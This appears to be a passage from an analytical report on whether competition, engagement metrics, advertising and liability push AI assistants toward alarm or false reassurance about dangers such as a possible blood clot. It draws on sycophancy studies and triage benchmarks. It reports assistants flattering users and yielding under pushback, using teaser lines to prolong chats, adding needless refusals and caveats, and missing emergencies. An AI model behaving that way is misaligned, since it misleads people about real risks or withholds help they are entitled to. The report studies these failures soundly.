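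The next default model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October version but better than the August version on OpenAI's tests for mental health and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI described the model's safety as comparable overall. The small decline is consistent with OpenAI having made the model more engaging, but a difference this slight could have many causes.

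### Comfort nobody asked for

Users soon complained about a different kind of comfort. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published on 3 March, acknowledged that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could sound "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about people's feelings. The older model used phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." When someone asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, it began by telling them they weren't broken. The new model was supposed to drop such phrases.

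Soothing of this kind addresses the user's feelings without telling them how serious the danger is. It can even cause alarm, since a calm user who asks about a sore calf and reads "Stop. Take a breath" may wonder what there is to panic about. A frightened user might find the line kind or patronizing, but it doesn't help them judge whether they have a clot.

Removing such phrases doesn't necessarily make an answer less flattering. In OpenAI's own example, GPT-5.3's answer no longer opened with comfort, but much of the comfort remained. It told the San Francisco user that dating there was harder for "high-quality people", listed the user's good qualities, and concluded that the trouble wasn't a personal failure, though the model had only the user's side of the story.

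Users had also complained about needless refusals and warnings. In reply to a request for help with the flight of an arrow over a very long distance, GPT-5.2 began with a long explanation of what it wouldn't do. GPT-5.3 began with the physics and included a question about the bow. This is some evidence against the idea that competition always rewards alarm, since people who want an answer can find repeated warnings irritating. OpenAI described the complaints but didn't report how many people made them.

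Some warnings are necessary, however. Of the 100 people with a sore calf, 90 won't need the caveat "If you become short of breath, call an ambulance." A company that removed whatever users found unnecessary would risk removing it too. OpenAI says it targeted only unnecessary caveats. It also reports 26.8% fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in fields such as medicine, law and finance when the model could search the web. But a test that counts false statements may not detect a missing warning.

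Later that month OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 again to reduce teaser-style phrasing, TechRadar reported. In an example from the company's showcase for the model, GPT-5.3 followed a long answer about baseball with an offer to explain why the offseason had felt quiet, "which is actually an interesting signal about MLB's next phase". This works like the "one more thing" farewell that kept people talking to companion apps. OpenAI was evidently willing to cut back on such teasers even though they may well have prolonged conversations, but it's unclear whether usage fell as a result.

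### What the companies measure now

In August 2026 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default models again. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised paying users more reliable facts and more focused answers. The Chinese version of the announcement, *改进 ChatGPT 中的 GPT‑5.6 Sol,并扩大免费用户的使用权限* (2026), also says the model offers useful corrections when simply agreeing would not help.

OpenAI's safety document for these models, *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no section on sycophancy, although the main GPT-5.6 card is a separate document. It reports results on emotional reliance from long, deliberately difficult conversations in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad replies. In these tests, 3.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke the company's rules, up from 1.1% for the previous model. In similar conversations about self-harm, the figure rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. Only the self-harm increase was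 statistically significant.

OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no such increase in trials with real users. As in April 2025, the company trusted live trials over a warning from another source. But this time it had checked for harmful replies in the trials, whereas the published account of the HH trial mentions only what users liked and how they used the product. An A/B test can help prevent bad behavior if the company measures that behavior.

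Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is a more detailed study of sycophancy in real use. The company sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness was the largest topic, at 27%. An AI grader judged whether Claude spoke frankly, held its position under pressure and gave only deserved praise.

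It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they account for about 3 of the 9 percentage points, and the average across all other topics was roughly 7%. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Someone who keeps insisting that a swollen leg is nothing, or that it must be a clot, might therefore get a different answer from someone who asks once.

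Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships that included this kind of pressure. During training, Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for its character. Users' ratings played no part in this step. The company also tested its newer models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it improved on other topics too.

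Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changed between the models. Its AI grader may also make mistakes, and Claude's users aren't typical of the public. But the study shows that a company can look for sycophancy in ordinary use and train against it without asking users which answer they prefer.

None of these measures directly tests whether an assistant makes dangers sound too big or too small:

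| Measure | Company | When it could miss a misjudged danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | OpenAI, Anthropic | When the error doesn't match what the user believes or wants to hear |
| Emotional reliance | OpenAI | When the answer is wrong but doesn't encourage dependence |
| Factual errors | OpenAI | When every statement is true but the emphasis or omissions mislead |

The figures also can't show which company's assistant is more sycophantic, because each company chooses its own conversations and grader. The test of 102 models described earlier is better for comparing companies, although it didn't include pushback from users.

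### Does coming back mean that it helped?

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. It cares more about whether users did what they came to do, and a short visit is often a good sign. OpenAI does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". When the piece was published, ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions.

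This argument is reasonable for many uses. A programmer whose code keeps failing will try another assistant, and one who opens ChatGPT every morning probably finds it useful. But OpenAI has a business interest in believing the argument. It has also presented record daily and weekly user numbers as evidence of growth, alongside its plans for advertising and commerce.

A company can't assume that the people who use its assistant most are the ones it helps most. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the problems, since lonely or unhappy people may turn to it more.

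A company that judges answers by whether users return the next day is especially likely to be misled when the questions are about danger, because a worse answer could bring more users back. Someone who gets a calibrated answer about a sore calf sees a doctor and may have no reason to mention the leg again. If the assistant instead says the pain is almost certainly harmless, that person may return the next day because it still hurts.

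Measuring over a longer period should help, because a user whose clot was caught in time has good reason to keep trusting the assistant. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term use could also come from an anxious person repeatedly asking for reassurance. To tell these apart, a company would have to check whether users were returning with new questions or the same one.

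## In which direction assistants err when they judge a danger

Triage tests come closer than the companies' own measures to showing how an assistant misjudges danger. Researchers describe patients to an assistant and compare its advice with doctors' judgments. Assistants err in both directions, but most send people to a doctor needlessly more often than they fail to send people who should go. The balance can differ between two models from the same company, and a short instruction can reverse it.

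### The first test of ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to ChatGPT. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, began testing it two days later, when it ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. Three physicians chose the right advice for each of the 60 cases: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency room now. For half the cases, they accepted either of two neighboring levels.

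The researchers ran each case in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender, whether care was hard to get, and whether friends or family had played the symptoms down. That made 960 answers. These are the results for the 480 answers where only one level was right:

| Right advice | Answers | Too relaxed | Right | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | – | 35% | 65% |
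| Doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 6% | 93% | 1% |
| Doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 1% | 77% | 22% |
| Emergency room now | 64 | 52% | 48% | – |

According to the abstract, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reprints, failures were concentrated in "non-urgent presentations (35%) and emergency conditions (48%)". These percentages are the shares of correct answers, though they look like failure rates. Pulse Today read the 35% correctly. Futurism's *Grok, Am I Sick?* reported that ChatGPT Health sent 64% of people who didn't need immediate care to the emergency room, but that figure covers any advice to see a doctor. Healthcare Brew (2026) made the opposite mistake, reporting that ChatGPT Health sent nobody to the emergency room without an emergency, when it did so in 35 of the 160 answers about patients who could have waited a day or two.

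The 52% figure comes from only two emergencies. Of the 33 misses, 28 involved an asthma attack and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences. When the researchers later added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it got all 128 answers right. Across all six emergencies, it missed 17%.

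One scenario, swelling in one calf after a long trip, closely resembles the sore calf. The physicians accepted advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or to go to the emergency room. Twelve scenarios had that pair of acceptable answers, and 2 of the 384 replies to them were too relaxed. ChatGPT Health therefore gave acceptable advice in at least 30 of its 32 replies about the calf.

### Squeezed toward the middle

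On a four-level scale from staying at home to going to the emergency room, mistakes at the two ends don't show that an assistant leans toward alarm or reassurance. Its advice can only be too urgent for a patient who should stay at home, and too relaxed for one who should go to the emergency room. Someone who picked levels at random would make the same kinds of mistakes, getting three quarters of each group wrong.

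ChatGPT Health's advice varied less in urgency than the patients' conditions did. It often recommended an appointment both to people who needed none and to people who needed emergency care. This may be because extreme cases are rare in training data, an explanation that one of the journal's reviewers suggested and Ramaswamy and colleagues adopted as possible. An assistant that slanted its answers toward what the average user expects, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, could produce the same pattern.

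The two middle levels of urgency are better evidence of which way an assistant tends to err, because it can rate those cases too high or too low. ChatGPT Health rated them too urgent 36 times and not urgent enough 10 times. But 22 of the 36 overestimates came from a single scenario, sudden weakness on one side of the face, which can look like a stroke.

A clear lean would look more like the results in Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They gave 112 invented psychiatric cases to 15 chatbots, using four similar levels of urgency. The table compares the errors:

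| Right level of urgency | ChatGPT Health: too relaxed | ChatGPT Health: too urgent | 15 chatbots: too relaxed | 15 chatbots: too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | – | 65% | – | 54% |
| Second | 6% | 1% | 0% | 80% |
| Third | 1% | 22% | 0% | 48% |
| Emergency | 52% | – | 6% | – |

The 15 chatbots made 786 mistakes, and 763 of them overstated the urgency. Every chatbot erred mostly in that direction. Chatbots that leaned toward reassurance would show the opposite pattern, getting most of the mildest cases right and underestimating the urgency when they made mistakes at any other level.

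The chatbots' instructions included definitions of the four levels, which might have made them cautious. But without those definitions, 40% of their recommendations were still too urgent and only 1% too relaxed. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a rival assistant, Copilot.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots were fairly good at ranking cases by urgency but differed, mainly in how serious a case had to be before they recommended faster care. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to recommend faster care than needed more often, as one would expect if their threshold were lower. If competition affects how assistants handle danger, shifting this threshold is a likely way, because training can move it without changing a model's medical ability.

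A low threshold for sending people to hospital can be sensible. If missing an emergency does 20 times as much harm as a needless trip, sending everyone with more than about a 5% chance of an emergency does the least harm overall, even if most of them turn out to be fine. An assistant can also over-triage without exaggerating the danger, by saying "This is probably nothing, but go tonight to be safe." Triage tests score the urgency of the advice, so that answer gets the same score as "You may be dying, so go tonight."

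The balance of errors also depends on the mix of cases. Across all the cases with a single correct level of urgency, ChatGPT Health overstated the urgency 119 times and understated it 43 times, but the test had twice as many home-care cases as emergencies. Suppose that of 1,000 real questions, 900 concern problems that need only home care and 10 concern emergencies. At the tested rates, 583 people would be needlessly advised to see a doctor and five would be told that an emergency could wait. Most users who noticed a mistake would have had an unnecessary appointment, but the five told to wait could suffer the most serious harm.

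The 65% over-triage rate comes from only four scenarios and varied widely among them. ChatGPT Health was too urgent in 31 of 32 answers about a young adult with rectal bleeding but in 13 of 32 about a sore throat. It over-triaged 34% of the home-care cases when it had test results and 95% when it didn't, and most people who ask an assistant about a symptom don't have blood tests to hand.

### When a friend says it's nothing

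Ramaswamy and colleagues came close to testing for sycophancy with variants in which friends or family had minimized the symptoms. In cases with two acceptable levels, ChatGPT Health's advice differed from its answer to the basic version 32 of 240 times when someone had minimized the symptoms, and 8 of 240 times when nobody had.

That is four times as often. The paper's odds ratio of 11.7, with a margin of error from 3.7 to 36.6, comes from a statistical model that compares answers within each case. Futurism reported it as the chatbot being "almost 12 times more likely" to downplay symptoms, confusing odds with probability and treating every change as a move toward reassurance. Of the 40 changes, 21 were toward less urgent care and 19 toward more.

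In urgent cases with a single right level of urgency, a remark playing down the symptoms did not make the advice less urgent. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the case in 15 of 112 answers with such a remark and 20 of 112 without one, a difference that could be chance. The remark made borderline advice less stable, but there is little sign here that ChatGPT Health simply agreed with it. The result might be different if the users themselves were sure nothing was wrong, or if they argued.

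The researchers also checked when ChatGPT Health displayed a "Help is available" banner with a suicide helpline. It appeared for only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior author Girish Nadkarni called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". But "erratic" describes them better, because the banner appeared in 17% of answers to people who had identified a method and 20% of answers to people who hadn't. It was missing from most answers in both groups, which is a serious failure.

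### OpenAI's reply and a repeat with newer models

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the company argued that ChatGPT Health is designed for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test required the chatbot to answer with a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. OpenAI also said that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still improving the product.

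Some of the reviewers had similar doubts. One didn't think the prompts resembled what a patient would write, and noted that the 16 variants hardly changed the answers, so the study didn't really amount to 960 separate tests. Another expected people in a true emergency to call for help instead of consulting a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the service is available at all hours and doesn't turn emergencies away. They also argued that a chatbot that fails with tidy clinical information is unlikely to do better with a patient's incomplete account.

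Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested that argument by giving the 60 cases to six newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used either the original wording or a patient's wording with the same facts, and either required a letter or let the model answer freely. Two other AI models then converted the free answers into letters. The share of emergencies that counted as under-triaged depended heavily on the format:

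| Wording of the case | Letter required | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's | 21% | 50% |

The free answers were less reassuring than the 50% suggests. When cases were described in the patient's wording, all of the supposed misses recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the graders counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". For diabetic ketoacidosis without test results, a typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency room if the levels were high or they couldn't check. The calibrated answer about the calf likewise recommends seeing a doctor today and calling an ambulance if you become short of breath. It would count as under-triage on this scale whenever the official answer was the emergency room.

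A physician who checked a sample of the models' replies disagreed with the official answer that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency room. If that physician is right, most of ChatGPT Health's misses weren't false reassurance.

An earlier version of the paper by Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggested that natural conversation improves the models' performance. They now say this isn't true in general, since free-text answers to the patient's wording scored slightly worse overall than letter answers. They didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their repeat of the study can't show how that product would have done in a better test.

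OpenAI's point about follow-up questions also depends on whether assistants ask them. Of the free answers to the patient's wording, 37% included at least one direct question to the patient. Real conversations can also make the advice less accurate. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a British trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues in which 1,298 adults worked through medical scenarios with one of three chatbots or a source of their choice, usually a search engine. The chatbots recommended the right care 56% of the time when the researchers entered the full scenarios. That fell to 44% when participants described the scenarios in their own words, no better than for people using other sources. Participants often left out information the chatbots needed.

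### Different assistants, opposite errors

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) compared 11 models on 269 patient messages based on real medical conversations and questions. Some messages had too little information to choose a level of care, so the right response was to ask for more. Each model received every message twice, once on its own and once with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Another AI model classified each answer. In the table, "missed care" is the share of patients needing professional care whom the model didn't send to it. "Needless care" is the share of all other patients whom it did send, including those it should have questioned first.

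| Model | Missed care, no instruction | Missed care, with instruction | Needless care, no instruction | Needless care, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 7% | 4% | 64% | 59% |
| Gemini Pro | 79% | 64% | 7% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 18% | 62% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 5% | 34% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 6% | 43% | 57% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 47% | 8% | 16% | 43% |

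Google's two models erred in opposite directions, although the company sells both in the same market. When given the instruction, Mistral Large 3 switched from mostly missing needed care to mostly recommending needless care, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the other way. With the instruction, 10 of the 11 models recommended needless care at a higher rate than they missed needed care, up from 8 without it.

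The models differ too much to support a single claim about how "AI" describes danger. Someone who asks about a symptom in a free app may get a model that leans differently from the one a paying customer gets. The test capped answers at about 225 words, which may have cut some off before they reached their advice. Hua and colleagues flagged 14% of the answers given without the instruction as possibly affected, so the extreme figures for individual models may not be reliable.

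When the right response was to ask for missing information, the models did so only 19% of the time without the instruction and 34% with it. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment instead. This weakens OpenAI's defense, at least for single messages, because an assistant that responds with advice straight away may never learn the fact that would have changed its advice.

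Tests of other products also mostly find over-triage. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that models asked directly to triage telephone callers over-triaged up to 44% of cases, although most of these researchers work for a company presenting its own alternative. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that the medical chatbot OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies in the Mount Sinai cases. All of these misses occurred when it was given only the symptoms.

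### Whether the errors are changing

If competition were steadily pushing assistants toward alarm, newer models should miss fewer emergencies and over-triage more, and the reverse if it were pushing them toward reassurance. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model in each of four families. The share of emergencies recognized rose by 7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4 for Grok, fell by 4 for Gemini Pro, and didn't change for GPT-5. These results show no common direction, though four pairs of models are too few to rule out a slow drift.

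Disclaimers have changed much more. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou (2025) measured how often language models' answers to medical questions included a statement that the AI is not a doctor or a substitute for one. The share fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. This fits the idea that companies remove what users find annoying, as OpenAI did with some of GPT-5.3 Instant's caveats. But the over-triage results suggest that an assistant can drop these disclaimers and still send people to hospital who don't need to go.

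Some newer models may be better at signaling when their reassurance is unreliable. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots missed 23 emergencies and expressed high confidence in their answer each time. *ELICITED* (2026) examined worse mistakes, in which a model put a patient from one of the two most urgent hospital categories into one of the two least urgent. Most models were about as confident in these mistakes as in their correct answers, or more so, but GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in the mistakes. Their lower confidence helps users only if the assistant expresses its doubt in the answer.

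### Dangers without a doctor's verdict

Even in medicine, the standard is imperfect. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to rate their psychiatric cases, two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Clinicians agreed least on the intermediate levels, where the chatbots also made most of their mistakes.

Outside medicine, the standard depends on the danger. A researcher could compare an assistant's description of crime in a city with police records and surveys of victims, or its account of sea-level rise with the ranges published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Sacerdote and colleagues judged news coverage of Covid-19 against case counts. Past losses on similar investments give only a rough standard for the risk of an investment, because the future may differ from the past.

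No accepted standard exists for judging estimates of the chance that advanced AI causes a global catastrophe. There are no past cases to count, and experts' estimates differ enormously. A researcher could check whether an assistant describes that disagreement fairly, or whether it gives worried and unworried users different answers. But nobody can show that a particular estimate is alarmist or falsely reassuring the way a physician can show that a sore throat doesn't need a hospital.

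### What would show that competition is responsible

These error rates don't show that competition caused the errors. Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that the lean toward urgency comes from frightening stories in the training data, or from safety training after bad publicity about chatbots and mental health. A model may also make errors because it is bad at medicine. Any of these problems could occur in a model built by a company with no rivals.

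An experiment could isolate the effect of users' approval. A company would train two copies of the same model, differing only in how much weight their rewards gave to users' ratings. It would then give both copies the same medical cases and compare their thresholds for calling a case an emergency. If the copy trained more heavily on ratings missed more emergencies and exaggerated the urgency of fewer cases, users' preferences would be pushing it toward reassurance. The opposite result would point to a push toward alarm. To test whether the copies tend to agree with users, the company would also need to include cases from both calm and frightened users.

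That would show what users reward, but not whether competition makes companies give those rewards more weight. To learn more, a company could take the winning and losing versions from each of its past A/B tests, run them through the same medical cases, and see which was more reassuring. If tone made no difference, the more reassuring version would win at least nine of ten tests only about 1% of the time. The company could then check whether return rates counted for more in its decisions when it was losing users to a rival.

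## How advertising, subscriptions and legal liability change the incentive

How much a company loses when a user leaves depends on how it makes money. Advertisers pay when users see or tap an ad. Subscribers pay the same fee however much they chat, and business customers may test the answers before they renew. Lawsuits add a cost almost entirely to false reassurance, because people sue over missed dangers and hardly ever over needless trips to the doctor.

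### What each kind of income rewards

Suppose, with invented figures, that each conversation costs a company 1 cent to run and brings in 2 cents from ads. A vague answer about the sore calf ("this could be several things") leads a worried user to start five more conversations, while a calibrated answer leads to none. The vague answer earns the company an extra 5 cents if ads fund the assistant, but costs it an extra 5 cents if the user pays $20 a month instead.

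The subscription seems to favor the better answer only weakly, because 5 cents is just 0.25% of $20. The company recovers the 5 cents if the habit of asking makes the user a quarter of a percentage point more likely to pay for another month. Subscriptions therefore give a company little reason to keep conversations short. They reward whatever makes people feel the assistant is worth keeping, which could be accuracy, comfort or agreement.

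Business customers are better placed to reward accuracy. A hospital can test an assistant on 1,000 old cases with known outcomes, far more than the 80 or so needed to catch an assistant that reports a 10 in 100 risk as 20 in 100. But businesses penalize the errors that cost them money. An insurer that pays for scans might not mind an assistant that recommends too few, and an employer afraid of lawsuits might prefer one that recommends too many. A customer that wants an assistant for writing code may never test how it describes dangers.

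In *The case for regulating AI companions*, Goedecke uses this difference between customers to explain why GPT-4o flattered people more than o3, another OpenAI model of the time. GPT-4o was the default for the general public, while o3 appealed to programmers and researchers, for whom flattery made a model less useful. This explanation is plausible, but Goedecke was relying on his own impressions, and the two models also differed in other ways.

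### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for American adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI's Romanian page about the test, *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), says the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's response to earlier ads. Free users can refuse ads if they accept fewer messages a day. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

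OpenAI reported that its ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August. It had more than a billion weekly users, so that is less than $1 per user per year, though many of those users had ad-free plans or lived in countries without ads. A Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year. Persuading one free user to subscribe was therefore worth about as much as a year of ad revenue from 100 average users.

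In most of these campaigns, advertisers pay for clicks or for results such as purchases. A long, anxious conversation that ends without a click earns nothing from them, so advertising rewards time spent with the assistant and return visits mainly because they create more chances to sell something.

The conversation about the calf shouldn't earn any ad money. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" during the test. The answer would still matter commercially, because a user who likes it may come back to plan a holiday and see ads then.

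However, it is hard to define what counts as "health". *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes checks that help keep ads out of sensitive conversations, and reports good results for WeightWatchers and a wellness brand called Dose. Their ads may have appeared beside recipes or exercise plans. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* questions whether a language model can tell which of the billions of personal queries people make are sensitive.

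For other dangers, the pressure from advertisers depends on what they sell. A company that sells burglar alarms gains if people think burglary is common, and one that sells a risky investment gains if people think losses are rare. If ads influenced answers, the same assistant could exaggerate the risk of burglary and play down the risk of losing savings.

OpenAI promises that ads don't influence answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the software that picks the ads runs separately from the software that writes the replies. This makes it hard for an advertiser to buy a favorable sentence. But ad income could still affect answers through A/B tests. If a company compared two versions of its assistant partly by how much ad money each brought in, the winning version's way of answering would reach every user, even though the ads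 stayed separate and labeled.

OpenAI has also promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and to put trust ahead of revenue. According to a commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026), the promise about time is harder to keep than those about keeping ads separate and protecting personal data. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is reassuring about the ads themselves, but a slanted answer that users liked wouldn't lower their trust either.

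OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that represent a business and that users can talk to after clicking its ad. Like a mechanic, a burglar-alarm company's agent would have a motive to exaggerate the problem it is paid to fix. ChatGPT itself mostly lacks that motive.

### What the other companies do

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads. Its post *Claude is a space to think* describes a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore the causes, while one with ads would also have to consider whether it could sell the user something. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward the company for how long people spend with Claude and how often they return.

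This argument also promotes Anthropic's own business, which relies on company contracts and subscriptions that have to be renewed too. Anthropic has not ruled out changing its mind, and has promised to explain why if it does.

Google seems to be moving toward ads in Gemini. In December 2025 its head of advertising said there were no current plans for them, but by April 2026 another executive was open to the idea. Horne (2026) reports in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that Google is now hiring an engineering director to build the ads. The listing describes models that combine clues from several messages to identify when someone might want to buy something. Microsoft's Copilot has shown sponsored listings below its answers since 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Google’s eyes long-rumored Gemini ad debut*.

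Meta can earn money from a conversation without showing an ad in it. Since 16 December 2025 it has used people's chats with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its other services, as Meta (2025) announced. A Japanese government review confirmed that Meta does this with the chats of users aged 18 and over, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026). Using chats this way rewards an assistant that gets people to talk about themselves, whether by soothing or worrying them.

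*Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Meta planned to personalize its AI's answers with data from other businesses. What people buy and read elsewhere could reveal what they already fear, which an assistant needs to know to agree with them.

In August 2025 Elon Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in the suggestions of Grok, the assistant made by his company xAI. A user who asked how to protect a house from burglars might then find a paid recommendation in the advice itself.

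### Does the source of income change the answers?

Advertising can't explain most of the sycophancy described so far. ChatGPT had no ads when its users preferred the flattering HH in an A/B test, and Claude has none now, yet both have been sycophantic. So were all 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested. Competition for subscribers, or simply for users, seems to be enough to produce sycophancy.

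Ads could still make the problem worse, but none of these results isolates their effect. Comparing free answers with paid ones wouldn't isolate it, because free users often get a smaller model. Comparing countries with and without ads wouldn't either, because the same model may serve both. A better test would ask successive versions of ChatGPT and Claude, from before and after February 2026, the same questions about danger. If ChatGPT's descriptions of danger changed and Claude's didn't, advertising would be one possible cause, but the companies also changed their training in that time.

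### When it pays to warn

Legal liability gives a company a reason to warn even when users would rather it didn't. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, C the cost to the company of a needless warning, and L the cost of missing a real danger. A warning costs C if there is no danger, and silence costs L if there is. So warning is cheaper when:

(1 − p) × C < p × L

p > C/(C + L)

If a needless warning costs 1 and a missed danger costs 99, it pays to warn whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 100. The needless warning costs something because it annoys users, and some of them may leave. The more easily they can switch to a rival, the higher C is:

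| Cost of a needless warning (C) | Cost of a missed danger (L) | Warn if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 100 |
| 11 | 99 | 1 in 10 |
| 33 | 99 | 1 in 4 |
| 11 | 1,089 | 1 in 100 |

In the second row, the sore calf is exactly on the threshold, and in the third, the company would not mention the clot. In the last row, annoying users costs 11 times as much, so legal costs also have to grow 11-fold to keep the threshold at 1 in 100.

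Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about their symptoms. The chance of serious illness is 0.5% for 600 of them, 3% for 300 and 20% for the other 100, so on average 32 are seriously ill. If the assistant warns everyone whose chance is above 1%, it warns 400 people, 371 of them needlessly, and misses 3 serious illnesses. If the threshold is 10% instead, it warns 100 people, 80 of them needlessly, and misses 12.

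Whether a company's threshold for warning users is alarmist or falsely reassuring depends on how its costs compare with the user's. Suppose that a needless visit to the doctor costs a user 10 units and a missed clot costs 990. The best threshold for the user is then a 1 in 100 chance of a clot. If one victim in ten sues and wins full damages, a missed clot costs the company 99 units on average. If a needless warning costs the company 1 unit, it will choose the user's best threshold by coincidence. If only one victim in 100 wins, the company's average cost for a missed clot falls to 9.9 units and its threshold rises to about 9 in 100.

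The source of income also affects C. Suppose that one needless warning in 1,000 makes a user leave for a year. Each needless warning then costs the company an average of 9.6 cents if the user is a subscriber paying $96 a year, and 0.1 cents if the user is a free user who brings in $1 a year from ads. If a missed danger costs $9.50 in expected damages, it pays to warn the subscriber when the risk is above 1 in 100 and the free user when it is above 1 in 9,500. On this calculation, competition discourages warnings much more when users pay. But a company that hopes to turn its free users into subscribers would value them at more than $1, which would narrow the gap.

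Companies can also avoid the choice by adding a standard disclaimer. "This is almost certainly a strain. I'm not a doctor" reassures the user, and the disclaimer may help the company in court. However, disclaimers in medical answers had almost disappeared by 2025, and OpenAI cut back GPT-5.2's caveats after users complained. Companies seem to have worried more about annoying users with disclaimers than about being sued for leaving them out. The advice itself seems more cautious, since assistants tend to send too many people to the doctor.

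### Lawsuits, inquiries and laws

The best-known lawsuits concern suicide. In October 2024 a Florida woman sued the companion service Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and made him dependent on it. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

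If OpenAI's figure is right, the Raine case doesn't fit the simple model in which a company either warns or stays silent. The dispute is largely about what ChatGPT told Raine between the warnings. A company that fears this kind of lawsuit has to change how its assistant behaves over months of conversation, which is harder than adding a helpline number.

Lawsuits have less effect on a company that can't pay. Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but at that price little may be left for victims. If a company can pay only a third of the damages it causes, a missed danger costs it 33 instead of 99, and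 its threshold rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 34.

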